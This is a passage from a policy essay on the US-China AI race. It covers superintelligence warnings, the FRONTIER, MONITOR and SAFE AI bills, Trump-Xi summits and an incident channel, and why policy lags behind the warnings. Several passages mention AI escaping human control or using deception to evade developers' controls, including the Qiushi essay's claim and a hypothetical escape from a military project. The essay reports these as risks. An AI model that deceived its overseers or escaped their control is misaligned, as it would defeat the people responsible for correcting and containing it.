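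The best evidence of support among former senior officials is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signers included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Their signatures show that the position is respectable among people who have handled crises, but two names are not enough to show that it is common. Former officials also no longer have to explain to a president what happens if China ignores the ban. The statement is short and does not say whether its signers would want the United States to stop alone.

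| Author or institution | Furthest step | Position |
|---|---|---|
| US-China commission, 2024 | None | Race to AGI |
| CSIS on federal rules | Mention | Published safety frameworks for developers |
| Aschenbrenner | Ranking | Race, and spend the lead on safety |
| Kissinger and Allison | Ranking | Negotiate limits with China |
| RAND's 2026 strategy | Ranking | Keep every option open |
| Scharre | Conclusion, for unsafe military AI | Avoid a race to deploy |
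| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Conclusion, for a crash program | Deter bids for dominance |
| Katzke and Futerman | Conclusion | Mutual restraint with verification |

The table doesn't show how many people hold each argument. Most of those who defend the claim at length are philosophers or AI safety researchers, and strategists who write about superintelligence are probably more worried than their colleagues. A survey of serving officers, intelligence analysts and defense officials would be much better evidence. It would need separate questions about a race that both sides join and a race that one side could stay out of. The polls usually quoted in this debate sample the public or AI researchers, whose views are a poor guide to what defense officials believe.

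### What Washington has done

Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, kept the goal of dominance but also proposed research on interpretability, control and robustness. The administration admitted in the plan that people poorly understand how frontier models work inside, and said that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. Control research was therefore partly a way to deploy AI sooner.

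In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study the path toward AGI and propose policies for adopting it and reducing its risks. The committee could assess whether loss of control or a rival's advantage is the greater risk, but creating it does not commit the Pentagon to any answer.

Official attitudes changed noticeably in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) places the turning point in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Before then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to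 them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Officials seem to have worried more about criminals misusing AI as a hacking tool, which is a more familiar problem, than about an AI system that nobody can stop. The hacking risk also gives them less reason to slow AI development. An official who fears Chinese hackers may want the best American model as soon as possible, so that defenders can find weaknesses before the hackers do.

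President Trump's statements on AI guardrails have been inconsistent. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails against rogue AI. Trump responded that such concerns were a hoax and that the only guardrail the country needed was a president with a high IQ, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. That month he also told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", as ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and remarked that superintelligence "may be too super".

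Trump's vocabulary makes these remarks hard to interpret. His administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, a change that Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* traces to a September executive order. An American official who talks about the risks of SI may mean a chatbot, a hacking tool or a machine that outthinks everyone. The change would also have sharply increased White House mentions of superintelligence that month, even if no one had become more worried about it.

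### Bills in Congress

Congress has moved further toward regulating frontier AI than the White House. The first large proposal was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. ArcaMax quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praising its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but objecting that it would override state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with laws in California and New York. It finds that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in the state laws, left out models that use deception to evade their developers' controls. But the draft did not require an incident to have caused actual harm, so it could have covered some warning signs that the state laws miss.

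In July, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July version would let a cabinet secretary suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances, according to Policy Gradients. It would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly leave states to regulate how people use AI.

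*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
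| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The possible speed limit in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to treating the race itself as the danger. Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, would do little about a system that escapes during training. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and forecasters such as the AI Futures Project expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then.

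Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. The worry is fair for any ban that tries to stop a technology early, because the warning signs of superintelligence are also the features of a good product. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

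An American law cannot by itself bind Chinese laboratories, so someone who supports a domestic ban must believe either that stopping alone is better than racing, or that an American ban would make a Chinese one likely enough to justify the risk. Sanders calls AI a national emergency, but a senator can agree with him about that and still reject both beliefs.

### What China says

Chinese officials have described loss of control in plain terms. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. The first version, released a year earlier, had already warned that AI might someday seek power and compete with humans for control. The framework is non-binding guidance.

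The strongest statement came on November 16, 2026, in an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a policy shift, and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

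Party journals are careful about what they print, so the essay is good evidence that a Chinese official can now say this in public without risking a career. It is weaker evidence of what Xi believes. It could still matter to American strategists, because a trust dilemma depends on whether each side thinks the other is afraid, and an essay written for Communist Party members is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech to foreigners.

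Chinese policy has so far aimed to make AI safer while developing it quickly. On November 3 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. The standards might reduce the chance of losing control of AI, depending on what they require. They might also encourage development, because companies would know what they are allowed to do.

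The Chinese scholars Jia and Wang (2026) also see standards as the place to begin international cooperation. In *Governing AI before it governs us*, they call technical safety standards the lowest common denominator among states. Standards are easy to negotiate because two rivals could agree on how to test a model without settling who should lead. This also limits them, since rivals that run the same tests can still race each other.

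Dong (2025) is more skeptical of this agreement in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article from Tsinghua University's security center. Dong describes scientists and policymakers in Shanghai nodding gravely as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Dong thinks this apparent consensus conceals a paradox, because conference after conference identifies the same risks.

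Meanwhile, Chinese companies are openly trying to automate AI research. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist describes AI that improves itself, the process the Qiushi essay warned about, as "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to expect AGI but not superintelligence. If that is right, a laboratory head could agree with the essay that an intelligence explosion would be terrible without connecting that danger to the product planned for next year.

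### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little visible result. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second Trump administration returned to the subject in May 2026, before a summit in Beijing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda because a model built in either country could be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. It accepted, however, that former American officials had good reason to be skeptical of such talks.

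American media reported that the Beijing agenda had three AI topics: unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by nonstate groups. The Wire China notes that neither government confirmed this. If the report is accurate, the first topic is the closest the two governments have come to scheduling a discussion of loss of control. Trump was vague about the result, saying he had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the discussion by saying that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced industry, according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). By his account, the American lead made the talks possible.

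Trump and Xi met again in Washington on September 24. That morning, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi did not quite agree, saying that the two countries have the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). China's official account of the talks put more weight on jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026), which is an easier subject for two rivals because both can blame someone else.

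The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the U.S. and China to tell each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal.

Even so, the channel is an achievement. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted this kind of contact with Beijing. Its value depends on whether a government would use it to report an embarrassing incident. An AI's escape from a secret American military project would be the most important incident to report, but also the one officials would most want to hide.

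Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and keeps human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

By Bessent's account, the main result in Shenzhen was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but his wording leaves its scope unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" that SI makes, and then to "major" actions and operations. The broader wording would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the narrower wording might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge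 of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work, and China's own record of the meeting is short.

An agreement of this kind addresses the passive form of loss of control, in which commanders hand decisions to machines, and it could prevent an accidental war. It does nothing about an AI that has escaped its operators' control, since such a system would act without human approval. It also does not restrict what either country can build. Bessent stressed that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

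Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether the warnings have slowed anything

There is no sign that an official warning has slowed frontier AI in either country. The Qiushi essay is less than three weeks old, so it has hardly had time to have an effect. Washington has had longer, but its voluntary evaluations let the government examine new models without requiring developers to slow down. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before during the same months when officials became more worried.

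OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down for a while in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". The companies made these decisions after their own incidents and on their own judgment, without a government order. The pauses also disprove the strongest version of the case for racing, that any American pause would be an immediate disaster. But a pause of days or weeks is a fairly easy test of that claim when the company is well ahead of its Chinese rivals.

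The American measure most likely to slow AI development, its restrictions on advanced chips, is aimed at China. The Commerce Department tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen summit, including for chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a longer lead could also help keep AI under control, but only if whoever is ahead uses the extra time for that, and Trump has opposed rules that would require it. Beijing will probably see the restrictions as proof that the United States wants dominance. Xi complained in July about the "overstretching" of national security, Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

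### Why policy lags behind the words

One explanation is that the people in charge don't believe the warnings. Trump's "hoax" remark is the best evidence for this, and his reference to a superintelligence that "may be too super" is some evidence against it. Other officials seem to believe some of the warnings. Bessent has urged the financial sector to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on banks, and calls Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous". An official who worries about these threats but puts the chance of losing control of an American system close to zero would support testing, a hotline and a faster American program, which is roughly what the administration has done.

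Officials and analysts most often give distrust as the explanation. In a May 2025 interview, Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause, because China might not. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears that America has to slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem.

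Thompson sets out the argument to question whether its proponents should be so confident that China won't slow down, and he went on to consult a dozen experts. That claim needs more support than it usually gets. In the two-state game, if the risk of losing control is high, a state in a trust dilemma needs to be fairly sure that its rival will race before racing itself. If the risk is only just above the threshold, a mild suspicion is enough. So an adviser who is unsure about China can be right to recommend racing or holding back, depending on how dangerous superintelligence is, and has to answer that question first.

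A researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, Liu Shengyu, applies the same reasoning to his own work in a blog post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to match his specialized programming within a year and grieves over it. He keeps going because he thinks other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and concludes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. Liu is writing about his career, not human survival, but like each government in a prisoner's dilemma, he believes his own restraint would change nothing.

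Distrust only partly explains why governments have not agreed to stop. A government that wanted to stop but doubted its rival would work hard to find out whether a verified agreement was possible, and RAND has proposed technology for that purpose. Yet before the September summit, while Xi was publicly open to keeping AI under human control, Trump declared that he wanted no change. Afterward he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi's words committed him to little, and Trump had reason to doubt them, but the objection Trump gave was not that China would cheat.

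Commercial pressure also favors speed. When Amodei announced his slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create "significant national security risk", so even the industry's leading advocate of caution accepts part of the case for speed. The heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX attended the state dinner for Xi. Transformer reports that senior officials have also discussed having the government take equity stakes in major AI companies. A government that owned shares in a laboratory would lose money by halting it. Officials in the European exercises faced the same conflict of interest.

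The last explanation is that people issue or dismiss warnings for tactical reasons. The trailing state gains from almost any mutual slowdown, so an American hawk may see Chinese calls for global governance as an attempt to catch up. A Chinese researcher may see Anthropic's warnings, which often come with support for chip controls, as an attempt to keep the best AI in American hands. The subtitle of Zhang's article refers to "the boy who cried wolf". Hawks can also use the race tactically. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that by making technological primacy a matter of national security, the administration can describe any slowing of American AI as dangerous.

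Motives are hard to prove, and a self-interested warning can still be true. A government's concessions are better evidence of its motives than its statements. If Beijing held back Zhipu's self-training model, or Washington accepted inspections of its largest data centers, the other side would have some reason to believe that the fear of losing control of AI was real. Neither government has publicly offered such a concession. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also committed to using AI to compete globally, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".
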